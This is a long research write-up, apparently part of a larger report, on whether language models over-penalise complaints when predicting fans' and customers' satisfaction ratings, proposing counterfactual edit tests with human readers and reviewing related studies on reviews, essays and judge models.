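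Comparing fans with the same predicted rating is more informative than grouping them by reported rating, because the limits of the scale and regression to the mean affect the error differently at each reported rating. The comparison avoids most of this problem, and the remaining bias makes an over-penalty harder to find. When predictions contain random error, a complaint is usually a further sign of a lower rating, so fans who complained should report slightly lower ratings than others with the same prediction. If they reported higher ratings, that would be good evidence that the model had over-penalised their complaints.

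Hong and colleagues already have the data for this, except for reliable labels of which comments contain a complaint, which people could add by hand. If the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, 200 comments with a complaint and 200 without, matched on predicted rating, would be enough to measure the difference to within about 0.3 points.

Reading only the worst predictions is not enough to show that problems cause low predictions, because a high share of problems among the misses means little without the share among the accurate predictions. Hong and Potteiger read the 44 support conversations with predictions at least two points too low and attributed 37 of them (84%) to an unresolved problem or to trouble with a product or process. But customers reported a problem in 76% of all the conversations in Potteiger's study of the fundraising company, although that is a different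 company.

The fundraising study comes closest to the missing comparison. Potteiger divided the conversations by whether GPT-5.4 had predicted that the customer was satisfied and whether it had detected a reported problem. Among customers predicted to be satisfied, those with a problem gave an average rating of 4.65 and those without one gave 4.57. An over-penalty would produce a difference in this direction, but this one is only 0.08 points on a five-point scale. Among customers predicted to be unsatisfied, those with a problem gave lower ratings, averaging 3.17 compared with 3.41 for those without one. The 3.41 average is very weak evidence because it appears, from the study's other counts, to rest on only about 17 customers.

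Each of these groups also combines several predicted ratings, so the predictions being compared are not quite equal. A problem in a support conversation is often just the customer's reason for getting in touch. For example, one customer counted as having a problem had asked how to delete a duplicate campaign and where to find a QR code, and rated the conversation a 5.

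## Whether a complaint lowers a model's rating more than a human reader's

Fans who complain differ from other fans in other ways too, so sorting real comments by whether they contain a complaint cannot fully isolate the complaint's effect on a prediction. A more direct test is to take a comment whose writer gave a known rating, make one version with a complaint and one without, and ask both human readers and the model what rating the writer gave. If the complaint lowers the model's estimate more than the readers', the model over-penalises it.

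Nobody appears to have published the full test on survey comments. Hong and colleagues suggest rewriting or reordering fans' comments as the next step, but the version they describe would measure only the model's ratings, not human readers'. It could show that complaints lower the predicted rating, as they should, but not whether they lower it too much. Researchers have carried out parts of the test on restaurant and film reviews.

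### The procedure

1. Draw comments at random from a survey that also recorded ratings. Choosing the model's worst misses would fill the sample with odd cases, such as fans who pressed the wrong number.
2. Write a second version of each comment. If it contains a complaint, delete the complaint, and if it doesn't, add one. Leave everything else alone.
3. Ask human readers to estimate the rating the writer gave, from 0 to 10. Each reader sees only one version of a comment, because anyone who saw both would notice what had changed and might exaggerate its effect.
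4. Give the model each version separately, with the same instructions and background information as the readers.

The test then gives the over-penalty as:

over-penalty = (model without complaint − model with complaint) − (readers without complaint − readers with complaint)

This formula leaves out the writer's own rating because a fan rated only the day they had, and nobody knows what they would have given if the parking had been cheap. Human readers can estimate a rating for either version, which is why the test needs them. The writer's rating is still needed to find out how much of the total shortfall comes from the model.

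### Dividing the shortfall

The gap between the writer and the model has two parts:

writer − model = (writer − readers) + (readers − model)

The first part, the human difference, covers whatever also misleads people who see only the text, such as fans not mentioning what went well. The second part is the model's own error.

In this invented case, the original comment contains a complaint and the edited version does not.

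| | Writer's rating | Readers' average | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the complaint | 9 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Without the complaint | unknown | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The model predicts a rating of 6.0 for the original comment, 3 points below the actual rating of 9. Human readers predict 7.8 on average, so they account for 1.2 points of that gap, and the other 1.8 are the model's own error. The complaint lowers the readers' average by 1.0 point and the model's prediction by 2.4, an over-penalty of 1.4 points. The remaining 0.4 points of the model's error persist when the complaint is removed, so they reflect generally low predictions, perhaps because the model assumes too low an average rating.

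Less than half of the shortfall in this case is an over-penalty. A study could have attributed all 3 points to the model if it had no human readers, or the model's whole 1.8 points to the complaint if it had no edited version.

Regression to the mean makes a single happy fan a poor guide to the human difference, which has to be averaged over fans at every rating, in the proportions in which they occur. The over-penalty doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use the writer's rating.

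### Readers can be wrong too

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared the emotion labels that writers, human readers and models gave to the same texts. They asked 123 social media users to label 729 of their own posts, using a list of 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post, as did five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

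Neither the models nor the human readers were good at identifying the emotions that writers had reported. The models had an F1 score of 0.40, where 1 means perfect agreement with the writer. Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, and readers who differed from the writer on at least two of these scored 0.28. The models did better because they found 50% of the emotions the writers had reported, compared with 29% for the more similar readers. The emotions that the models and the similar readers chose were correct about 38% of the time in both cases.

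If the same were true of ratings, a model could penalise complaints more than human readers do and still predict the writers' ratings more accurately. The formula would show an over-penalty, even though the readers were giving complaints too little weight. Only the writers' ratings can reveal this, so the test needs ratings from both readers and writers.

The human result also depends on who the readers are. People who go to baseball games probably have a better idea of how other fans rate a day with expensive parking than people who have never been to a game. Testing both groups would show how much of the human difference comes from unfamiliarity with the setting.

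### Controls

Adding a complaint to a text can lower its rating for reasons other than the complaint itself. The table gives invented examples of versions that would help to separate the possible causes.

| Change to the comment | Example | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Add a neutral sentence of equal length | "We sat on the first base side, about ten rows up." | Whether any extra sentence lowers the rating |
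| Add praise | "The man who scanned our tickets was really friendly." | Whether the model overreacts to every change, good or bad |
| Add a mild complaint | "The line for hot dogs was a bit slow." | Whether the penalty depends on how serious the complaint is |
| Add a severe complaint | "A security guard shoved my son." | The same |
| Move the complaint | Complaint first, then last | Whether the model gives the opening or the ending too much weight |
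| Put the same complaint in a warm and a lukewarm comment | "Loved it" or "It was fine", plus the slow line | Whether praise softens the penalty less for the model than for readers |
| Show or hide the survey question | "Please tell us why you selected that number." | Whether the model lacked information about why fans were writing |

The neutral sentence is the baseline. If adding it lowers the model's rating by 0.3 points but leaves the readers' average unchanged, 0.3 points of the apparent over-penalty come from lengthening the comment.

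Testing added praise as well as complaints matters because GPT-4.1 seems to exaggerate differences between fans. Suppose a complaint lowers the readers' average by 1.0 and the model's rating by 2.4, while praise added to a lukewarm comment raises the readers' average by 0.5 and the model's rating by 1.2. The model's rating changes 2.4 times as much as the readers' average in both cases. The model over-penalises the complaint by 1.4 points, but it also overreacts to praise, so a special sensitivity to complaints would be the wrong explanation. The praise has to go into a lukewarm comment because a glowing one leaves little room for the rating to rise.

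Comparing penalties for mild and severe complaints can distinguish a model that gives all complaints too much weight from one that barely considers how serious they are. Readers might take off 0.3 points for a slow line and 2.5 for a shove, while a model takes off 1.8 and 2.6. Such a model would be reacting mainly to the presence of a complaint, and nearly all of its over-penalty would fall on fans with minor complaints.

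If models penalise complaints "regardless of context", the over-penalty should be larger in the warm comments than in the lukewarm ones.

If showing the survey question shrinks the model's penalty more than the readers', part of the over-penalty arose because the text alone didn't make clear that fans were explaining a score. Giving the model and the readers the true average rating in some runs would also be useful, to remove any false over-penalty caused by assuming too low an average.

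### Writing the edited versions

Removing a complaint cleanly is hard. The fan who called the $40 parking a "rip off" also wrote that they would return only if invited or if they won tickets. Deleting only the parking complaint leaves a comment from a fan who thought everything was great but doesn't want to come back. Deleting both sentences also removes the statement about returning, which a reader might take as stronger evidence of a low rating than the parking complaint.

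*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) sets out six conditions for a valid edit. The edit must change the opinion of the chosen aspect and leave opinions of everything else the same. The edited sentence must also keep the rest of its meaning, differ as little as possible from the original, read fluently and not contradict itself. Changing "The trackpad is nice and smooth" to "The trackpad is poor and smooth" fails because the new sentence both praises and criticises the trackpad. Replacing "easy to use" with "a bad laptop" fails because it criticises the whole product.

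Rafiuddin and colleagues check the edits automatically, partly with a model that classifies sentiment. For this test, people should do at least some of the checking, because a sentiment model might share the bias being tested. It could reject a good edit by treating one mild complaint as a change in the whole comment's sentiment.

People can also write the edits, but this is expensive. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT edit restaurant reviews, then compared how much its edits and human edits of the same reviews changed five sentiment models' ratings. When the prompt included a few examples, the average error was 0.30, where zero means the effects matched exactly. The best method of pairing each review with a similar existing one had an error of 0.52. Edited texts, even those written by a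 model, therefore seem to isolate the effect of one detail better than matched real texts.

Instructions for editing the text still need care. When Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make a patient's cough milder and mentioned that this could affect the sore throat, one version softened the description of the sore throat and another barely changed it. When they told GPT-4 to keep the other symptoms fixed, it changed only the cough. The model under test should probably not write its own edits, since it might produce wording it is unusually sensitive to.

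Researchers can also generate every text from scratch. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) describe human-written edits as costly and an "imperfect proxy" for the text a person would have produced under different circumstances. They specify how the facts of a case affect one another, change one fact, and have a model write the text that follows from each set of facts. Comments made this way could measure an over-penalty, but not the human difference, because no real fan wrote them and gave a rating.

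### How many comments the test needs

Each comment gives one estimate of the over-penalty. These estimates vary mainly because readers disagree with one another and because the model may over-penalise some complaints more than others. GPT-4.1's predictions barely change between runs, so randomness in the model adds little to the variation.

Let σ be the standard deviation of individual readers' estimates for the same text, *k* the number of readers per version, τ the standard deviation of the true over-penalty from comment to comment, and *n* the number of comments. If different readers see the two versions, the 95% margin of error for the average over-penalty is about:

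1.96 × √[(τ² + 2σ²/*k*) / *n*]

The table assumes that σ is 1.5 points and τ is 1 point. A small pilot study would provide better figures.

| Comments | Readers per version | Reader estimates needed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 2,000 | ±0.19 |
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | ±0.17 |
| 400 | 5 | 4,000 | ±0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4,000 | ±0.11 |

Even the smallest of these designs would easily detect an over-penalty of 1.4 points. If only the average across comments matters, then for a fixed number of reader estimates, adding comments is better than adding readers per comment. With two readers per version, the result for any single comment would be very unreliable.

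Comparing the over-penalty for warm and lukewarm comments takes more data. With 200 comments of each kind and five readers per version, the margin of error for the difference is about ±0.27 points.

These margins also hold only if the complaints vary. If researchers insert the same sentence about parking into 200 comments, they will learn mainly about that sentence rather than complaints in general. They need many different complaints, and the margin should account for any that appear in more than one comment.

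### Edited restaurant reviews

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) already provides much of the material for a version of this test. It started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Paid workers rewrote each review as it would have read if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. The rewritten review could praise that aspect, criticise it or not mention it. Five people then rated each of the 15,089 texts, including the originals, from 1 to 5 stars.

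In 99% of the edits, a majority of the people who checked the text agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. At least three of the five raters chose the same star rating for 88% of the texts.

Abraham and colleagues report how much each kind of edit changed the average human rating. They also trained BERT, a much smaller and older model than GPT-4.1, to predict the ratings, and report how much the same kinds of edit changed its predictions. All figures in the table are in stars.

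| Aspect | Complaint removed: readers | Complaint removed: BERT | Praise removed: readers | Praise removed: BERT | Complaint turned into praise: readers | Complaint turned into praise: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.37 | +1.00 | −1.02 | −0.82 | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.91 | +0.89 | −0.53 | −0.45 | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.91 | +0.79 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.93 | +1.27 |
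| Noise | +0.48 | +0.44 | −0.47 | −0.23 | +0.72 | +0.75 |

The first column shows how much each complaint lowers human readers' ratings. A complaint about service lowers the rating by 0.91 stars, or about 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Complaints about food lower it more, and complaints about noise lower it about half as much. For everything except noise, a complaint lowers the rating considerably more than praise raises it. This may be partly because many reviews containing praise are already near the top of the scale. A model that gives complaints more weight than praise could therefore just be matching human readers.

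By this measure, BERT penalised complaints less than readers did for all four aspects, by 0.37 stars for food and by 0.12 or less for the others. But when an edit turned a complaint about service or ambiance into praise, BERT's rating rose more than the readers' average did, by 0.44 stars for service and 0.34 for ambiance.

These two results are hard to reconcile, partly because the readers' own figures don't add up. Removing a service complaint raised their ratings by 0.91 stars, and removing praise lowered them by 0.53. If the effects added up, turning a complaint into praise would have raised ratings by about 1.44 stars, but the actual increase was 0.98. Each kind of edit involves a different set of reviews, so the averages need not add up. The readers' figures also cover the whole collection, including texts used to train BERT, so they may not be based on the same reviews as BERT's. For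 these reasons, small differences between the columns don't mean much.

BERT's results are also weak evidence about GPT-4.1. Unlike GPT-4.1 in the baseball studies, BERT was trained on the same kind of human ratings that it was then compared with, so it could learn from them how much a complaint should lower a rating.

Researchers could easily test a current model on these reviews by having it estimate the stars for every text, then comparing the drops in its ratings with the drops in readers' ratings for the same pairs. Because each text has labels for all four aspects, they could also check whether a service complaint lowers the model's rating more than readers' ratings when the food and ambiance are good. Nobody seems to have published these average drops for a current model. Gat and colleagues ran two Llama 2 chat models on these reviews without special training, but their main results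 concern how well other methods could reproduce the changes in the models' ratings, not how large those changes were.

The collection has some weaknesses for this purpose. Many of the edits changed most of the text, so a fall in the rating may not be due to the complaint alone. The reviews have been public since 2022, so newer models may have seen them in training. The star ratings come from readers, so they can't be used to measure the human difference. A good result on restaurant reviews would not show how a model treats surveys, where satisfied customers may complain more freely.

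A model may not react more strongly than people do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) made a similar comparison on a different subject, measuring how far ratings of various scenarios moved when a change in wording altered their meaning. Human ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, GPT-4's by 0.42 and Llama 3.1's by 1.18. These averages ignore direction, so disagreement among the human raters could have inflated the human figure, but the models clearly did not overreact.

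### Film reviews that people and GPT-4o read differently

A much larger study, *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?* (Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), compares GPT-4o with human readers on 150,030 unedited sentences and fragments from film reviews. At least three people had scored each text from very negative to very positive, and the researchers sorted the average scores into negative, neutral and positive. GPT-4o then put each text into one of the same three categories.

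| Human readers | GPT-4o: negative | GPT-4o: neutral | GPT-4o: positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 35,349 | 7,203 | 230 |
| Neutral | 14,408 | 39,082 | 3,990 |
| Positive | 2,505 | 15,601 | 31,661 |

GPT-4o and the readers gave opposite ratings to 2,735 texts. The readers found 2,505 of these (92%) positive, while GPT-4o found them negative. The texts that readers rated neutral are a fairer check, because the model could err in either direction. GPT-4o called 14,408 of those negative and 3,990 positive.

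This is good evidence that a model can interpret the same words more negatively than people do. Differences between writers and human readers can't explain the result, because the comparison doesn't involve the writers. However, the result doesn't show that complaints are the cause, and the researchers' analysis of individual cases suggests that many had a different cause.

Messerschmidt and colleagues examined 457 of the texts that GPT-4o and human readers had judged in opposite ways. Readers had rated about half of these strongly positive, while GPT-4o had called them negative. In that half, the researchers classified 34 as contradictions, such as "You'll gasp appalled and laugh outraged". Another 40 involved comparisons, and 20 involved a reviewer coping with disturbing material, as in "Ends with scenes so terrifying I'm still stunned". GPT-4o also called a text negative for praising a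 film's "powerful commentary on how governments lie". All three reviewers quoted here were recommending films about unpleasant things, not complaining.

Other models make similar mistakes. *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B scored sentences about violence, death and crime too negatively even when the story around them was positive. *LLM-REVal* (2025) studied models as reviewers of scientific papers. It paired papers about limitations with papers proposing new methods that human reviewers had given the same score, and the models gave the papers about limitations lower scores.

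The complaint test therefore needs one more control, a sentence that mentions something unpleasant without complaining about it. For example, a fan might write that it poured in the third inning and nobody left. If adding this sentence lowers the model's rating but not the readers', the model is reacting to unpleasant subjects in general.

The researchers also gave their own verdicts on the 457 texts. They agreed with GPT-4o in only 18% of cases where it was negative and readers were positive, but in 71% of cases where it was positive and readers were negative. This appears to confirm that GPT-4o's negative judgements were usually wrong. However, the researchers chose the positive interpretation in about three-quarters of all cases, whether it was GPT-4o's or the readers', so their verdicts may partly reflect a generous standard.

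The prompt may also have contributed, because its instruction to rely only on the text could have discouraged GPT-4o from treating a terrifying horror film as a good one. Many of the texts were also fragments with little context, such as "Going to win any academy awards".

The errors on French product reviews are more directly linked to complaints. In *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, 67% to 79% of the positive reviews that large models classified as negative, depending on the model, contained a word such as "mais" (but), "problème" or "malheureusement" (unfortunately). Their writers were satisfied overall but mentioned specific faults, much like the happy baseball fans. But these errors were few, and the study doesn't report how many correctly classified positive reviews contained the same words. Deleting the mention of the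 fault from each review and running the models again would show whether it caused the error.

### Swapping criticism for praise

Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, changed criticism into praise while keeping the product the same, but they measured choices, not ratings. Five openly available models had to pick the cheaper of two products that met a list of requirements, or the only one that did. Before the task, the models saw a review that praised or criticised one product for something irrelevant, such as its packaging, so the right answer was the same either way.

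| Product reviewed | Change in probability of the wrong choice after praise | Change after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| The right choice | +0.15 points | +2.40 points |
| The wrong choice | +19.24 points | +17.10 points |

Replacing criticism with praise raised a product's chance of being chosen by 2.19 percentage points on average, while changing which product the review discussed had an effect of 16.89 points. Even a critical review of the wrong product made the models much more likely to choose that product.

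These results don't show whether models over-penalise complaints when they predict ratings, even though criticism hardly counted against a product. The models were supposed to ignore the reviews and didn't have to estimate how satisfied the reviewer was. A model could interpret a criticism correctly and still be right to give it no weight in the choice. The study also had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have reacted more or less strongly than the models.

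The result does show why the complaint test needs a neutral sentence as a control. Mentioning something can affect a model's answer far more than what the text says about it, so without the neutral sentence, researchers could mistake the effect of mentioning the parking for the effect of complaining about it.

In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues had eight models read an account of things going badly or well, then choose between a more cautious and a less cautious action. On average, bad accounts lowered the share of less cautious choices by 25 percentage points and good accounts raised it by the same amount, so the models as a group did not give bad news more weight. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception, as bad accounts lowered its share by 50 points, from 50% to almost zero, while good accounts raised it by only 17. Caution after bad news is often sensible, so this is not evidence that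 models over-penalise complaints in ratings, but it suggests that the complaint test could give quite different results for different models.

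## Whether training on reviews is the cause

The complaint test could show that a model over-penalises complaints, but not why. Training on online reviews is one possible cause. The model could also have exaggerated the negativity of human writing in general, or become harsher when its developers trained it to follow instructions.

To find the cause, researchers would have to change a model's training data and then measure the over-penalty again. Neither baseball paper reports such an experiment, and neither do the related studies of essays, product reviews, judge models, peer review and review summaries. The related studies do show, however, whether models make the errors we would expect if training on reviews were the cause.

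### Training with and without reviews

The most direct experiment is to train two models from scratch on text that differs only in whether it includes reviews. Researchers could find the reviews with a classifier like the one Wettig and colleagues used to sort web pages by format, and replace them in one model's training text with an equal amount of other writing. They would then give both models the same instruction training, with no examples of predicting star ratings, and run the complaint test on each.

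Removing reviews also removes much of the training text about restaurants, queues and refunds, so the second model might simply have learned less about customers. A third model, trained on all the reviews but with their scores shuffled at random, would help to rule this out. Its training data would contain the same complaints and the same scores just as often, but it would have little chance to learn that complaints go with low scores. If reviews are the cause, the over-penalty should be large in the first model and much smaller in the other two.

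The mean signed error would be a poor measure in this experiment, because training on reviews may also raise predictions. The average Amazon rating corresponds to about 8 out of 10. A model that had never seen a review might assume a lower average and predict lower ratings for everyone, even if it penalised complaints less.

Two models trained on the same text can also turn out differently by chance. If the over-penalty varied between such models with a standard deviation of 0.3 points (an invented figure), comparing three models of each kind would give a margin of error of about ±0.7 points, and comparing ten of each would give about ±0.3. Training that many models is affordable only if they are small, and small models may be too weak to estimate ratings well.

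### Fine-tuning on reviews and on surveys

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, is much cheaper. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on reviews and their stars, and another on survey comments and their ratings, with the same number of examples and the same mix of ratings in each set.

Comparing the two copies would reveal little about the cause. Each will learn the complaint penalty that fits its own examples, so the review-trained copy will penalise complaints more if complaints go with lower scores in reviews. The survey-trained copy should stop predicting too low on average whichever explanation is right, because its examples also show the usual rating and what fans tend to leave out.

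Comparing the review-trained copy with the original model is more useful. If the original model already treated survey comments like reviews, its complaint penalty should be close to the copy's and well above the human readers'. Suppose readers take off 1.0 point for a complaint and the review-trained copy takes off 2.5. A penalty of 2.4 from the original model would fit the review explanation, but a penalty of 1.1 would not. Even a close match would show only that reviews can produce a penalty of that size, because the original model could have learned it from other text.

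There is some evidence that a model trained on one kind of text can mislabel another. *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) tested RoBERTa, a small model that other researchers had fine-tuned to label social media posts as positive, negative or neutral. RoBERTa mislabelled 27% of the neutral posts in the collection it had trained on and 57% of those in a second collection, where it called 43% negative and 14% positive. A similar model trained on the second collection mislabelled only 21% of the same posts. If training on reviews is the cause, a model moved from reviews to surveys should show the same shift toward negative labels, but RoBERTa had learned its labels from posts, not reviews.

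### Before and after instruction training

Comparing a base model with its instruction-trained version would show whether an over-penalty appears before or during instruction training. Base models often don't follow instructions, so researchers could give both versions an unfinished survey form, with the comment filled in and the rating blank, and compare the probability each version assigns to each rating.

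If the base model already over-penalised complaints, the cause would have to be in its pretraining text. If only the assistant model did so, the cause would be in instruction tuning, perhaps in exercises that pair reviews with star ratings. Neither result would show that reviews were the cause, because both stages include many other kinds of text.

The closest evidence comes from a study of monetary gains and losses by Marks and Vollberg, who ran each model many times as a set of simulated participants. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, rated gains more intensely than losses for 62% of its simulated participants, compared with 78% across the nine chat models. The positive lean was therefore present without instruction training, although instruction training may have strengthened it. But the study did not include the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B, the base model's data came from an earlier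 round, and Marks and Vollberg call the result preliminary.

### Tracing a penalty to training texts

Researchers can also estimate which training texts contributed to a prediction without retraining the model. If *f*(*x*) is the predicted rating for comment *x*, removing one text *z* from a training set of *n* texts changes the prediction by roughly:

change in *f*(*x*) ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

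Here *L*(*z*) is the model's error in predicting text *z*, ∇ is how fast a quantity changes as the model's internal settings change, and *H* describes how the average training error curves around the final settings. To trace a complaint penalty, researchers would replace *f*(*x*) with the prediction for the comment without the complaint minus the prediction for the comment with it.

If reviews are the cause, negative reviews with low scores should contribute more to the penalty than other texts of the same length. The formula can be a poor approximation for large models, so researchers would need to check it by removing the most influential texts and retraining. They would also need the training text, which OpenAI has not published for GPT-4.1. A model has to learn even a correct complaint penalty from some of its training text, so a large contribution from reviews would mean little unless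 the model penalised complaints more than people do.

The table lists the result each explanation predicts. A model that assumes too low an average rating can appear to over-penalise complaints when it does not, so each experiment should include runs in which the model is given the true average.

| Experiment | Reviews taught the model to over-penalise | Comments leave out what ratings include | The model assumes too low an average |
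|---|---|---|---|
| Train with reviews, without reviews, and with shuffled scores | Large over-penalty only in the first model | No over-penalty in any of them | No over-penalty, but the general level of predictions may differ |
| Compare a model with copies fine-tuned on reviews and on surveys | Original model's penalty close to the review-trained copy's | Original model's penalty close to human readers' | Original model's penalty close to human readers', but all its predictions too low |
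| Compare a base model with its instruction-trained version | Over-penalty in both, or only after exercises with stars | No over-penalty in either | General level may change, but the penalty does not |
| Trace the penalty to training texts | Low-scoring reviews produce a penalty larger than human readers' | Reviews may contribute, but the penalty matches human readers' | Reviews may contribute, but the penalty matches human readers' |

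### What the essay-marking study measured

Hong and colleagues write that their reworded prompt acts on "a documented bias, not a hypothetical one". As documentation, they cite the essay-marking study by Kucia and colleagues, which did not involve customers, complaints or reviews.

The study used three collections of essays. One contained 24,728 essays by American school students, each with one overall mark from 1 to 6. The other two contained 6,482 and 8,487 essays by people learning English, with separate marks from 1 to 5 for different qualities of the writing. Three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS marked all the essays.

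Hong and colleagues are right that the harshness persisted across models and prompts, but its size varied widely. The mean signed error ranged from −0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B, scoring the school essays with a full marking guide, to −1.57 for GPT-OSS 120B, scoring one set of learners' essays with a brief instruction.

The models' harshness also depended on what they were marking. These are the mean signed errors for Llama 3.1 70B, the most accurate of the five, on the learners' essays.

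| Quality marked | Brief instruction | Full marking guide |
|---|---|---|
| Content | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| Cohesion | −0.12 | −0.55 |
| Organisation | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| Syntax | −0.48 | −0.73 |
| Language | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 | −0.67 |
| Phraseology | −0.74 | −1.07 |
| Grammar | −1.04 | −0.95 |
| Conventions (such as punctuation) | −1.05 | −1.03 |

The model was slightly generous about content and about a point too harsh on grammar. Kucia and colleagues suggest a reason unrelated to reviews. Their prompts left out the students' ages, school levels and first languages, which human raters normally allow for, so the models may have held learners to the standard of a native speaker. That is more like assuming the wrong average than over-penalising complaints.

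Kucia and colleagues looked for the smallest number of essays that would show a bias, adding five at a time until a 95% confidence interval for the mean error excluded zero. Five essays were enough to detect Llama 3.1 70B's harshness on both grammar and conventions. With the marking guide, the same model's much smaller bias on the school essays took 515 essays to detect in one part of the collection and 1,460 in another.

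Five errors in the same direction are enough to exclude zero, but a model equally likely to err up or down would produce that about one time in 16, so five is a little optimistic. Still, the average signed error on grammar (−1.04) was nearly as large as the average absolute error (1.06), so almost all the wrong marks were too low. The harshness was therefore consistent, but Kucia and colleagues state that they did not investigate whether it came from the training data or from later tuning.

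### Errors on product reviews

If a model learned from reviews how much to lower a rating for a complaint, it should show little bias when it predicts reviewers' star ratings. A large bias on that task would therefore be evidence against training on reviews as the cause.

In the largest relevant study, *Using LLMs as sentiment analyzers to predict review helpfulness*, Winter, Zacharias and Hartwig (2026) collected 28,900 reviews of products such as phones, printers and mascara, and had GPT-4 estimate the stars from the text. The estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual stars. About 37% were wrong, but only about 5% were wrong by two stars or more.

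Winter and colleagues report the size of GPT-4's errors but not their direction, so the study cannot show whether the model guessed too low overall. The average error was largest for one-star reviews, where GPT-4 could err only by guessing too high. After adjusting for review length and product type, the average error was about a third of a star larger for one-star reviews than for five-star reviews. This pattern does not look like harshness, but regression to the mean would also produce it if most reviews were positive.

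Four-star reviews are the closest match to the satisfied fans who complain. GPT-4's average error on them was more than a quarter of a star larger than on five-star reviews, and nearly as large as on one-star reviews. If GPT-4 usually mistook four-star reviews for three-star ones, that would be evidence of a negative bias even on reviews, but it could equally have mistaken them for five-star reviews.

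Winter and colleagues already have the data to settle this and to compare the model with human readers. They showed 400 of the reviews to 1,063 people, who each read one and guessed its star rating. Each extra star of error by GPT-4 went with an extra 0.39 stars of human error on average, so the reviews that misled the model also tended to mislead people. By recording whether each guess was too high or too low, they could separate any shortfall in the predicted ratings into a part that people share and a part specific to the model. The sample has equal numbers of reviews at each star rating, so an overall average would have to be reweighted to match the real mix of ratings.

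### French and Japanese reviews

*Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* found that three large models misclassified many more positive than negative French reviews, but found no significant bias on 500 Japanese reviews from the same Amazon collection. GPT-5.4 misclassified 14 positive and 6 negative Japanese reviews, Claude 12 and 8, and Gemini 11 and 8.

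All three models leaned the same way in Japanese as in French, but less strongly, and these results do not establish that the difference between the languages is real. For GPT-5.4, accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on positive reviews than on negative ones in French, and 3.2 points lower in Japanese. The difference between these gaps is about 1.7 times its standard error, which chance could produce, and the ratio is slightly smaller for the other two models.

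If the difference is real, training on reviews could explain it only if models had learned too strong a link between complaints and low scores in French but about the right one in Japanese. The study suggests more simply that the models gave explicit negative words too much weight, and that French reviewers use more of these words because they criticise openly, whereas Japanese reviewers are more often indirect. Having to choose between positive and negative may also have made the models' answers more negative.

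The study also cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 tended to misclassify negative reviews as positive, while GPT-4 did the opposite. Both are OpenAI models and were presumably trained on many reviews, so training on reviews does not by itself determine which kind of error a model makes.

The direction of a model's bias also depends on the kind of text. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 64% of the neutral posts in one collection positive and 22% negative, but 33% positive and 43% negative in the other. A constant negative bias learned from reviews would not change direction between collections. An OpenAI model also labelled as negative a neutral post that only expressed surprise that the next day was Monday. Chen and colleagues suspect that models learn such associations between words and sentiment from their original training text, but they measured only correlations between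 types of words and errors.

### Judge models and negative cues

Developers often use language models as judges of other models' answers. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these judges on answers to 4,500 questions. They added favourable or unfavourable cues, such as a note about what earlier reviewers had thought of an answer, without changing the answer's content. The judges scored every version from 1 to 10.

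Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by between 0.36 and 0.94 points, depending on the judge. Favourable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24, even excluding two kinds that lowered it. Scores from GPT-4.1, the model used in the baseball studies, changed least in both cases. The judges' average score before any cues was between 5 and 6, which left enough room at the top of the scale that a ceiling does not explain the difference.

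This is the best evidence that bad signals can change a model's score more than good ones. The results for individual cues give less support to the idea that training on reviews is the cause. The figures below are the average changes in score for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviewers' opinion | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's social group | −0.19 | −0.94 |
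| Claimed source (GPT-4 or GPT-2) | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Claim about revision | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

Negative tone barely changed the score, although a model that had learned to link negative wording with low scores should have reacted to it. The largest drop came from a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, which reads like text from a review site. But a note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score. Mentioning reviewers at all seems to have lowered the score by about a point on average, with good opinions raising it by about half a point and bad ones lowering it by about the same amount.

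Complaints also differ from the cues, which the judges should have ignored, because a customer's complaint is real evidence about the rating. In a human evaluation, changing an answer's length or tone did not affect its rated quality, but the evaluation did not cover the other kinds of cue.

Xu and colleagues also found patterns of internal activity associated with the lower scores. Adding such a pattern while the model judged an ordinary answer lowered the score, and subtracting it in a biased case moved the score back toward normal. Random patterns of the same strength had less than a tenth of the effect. Researchers could look for a similar pattern behind a complaint penalty, but they would still have to find out which training texts produced it.

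### Generous and harsh scores in peer review

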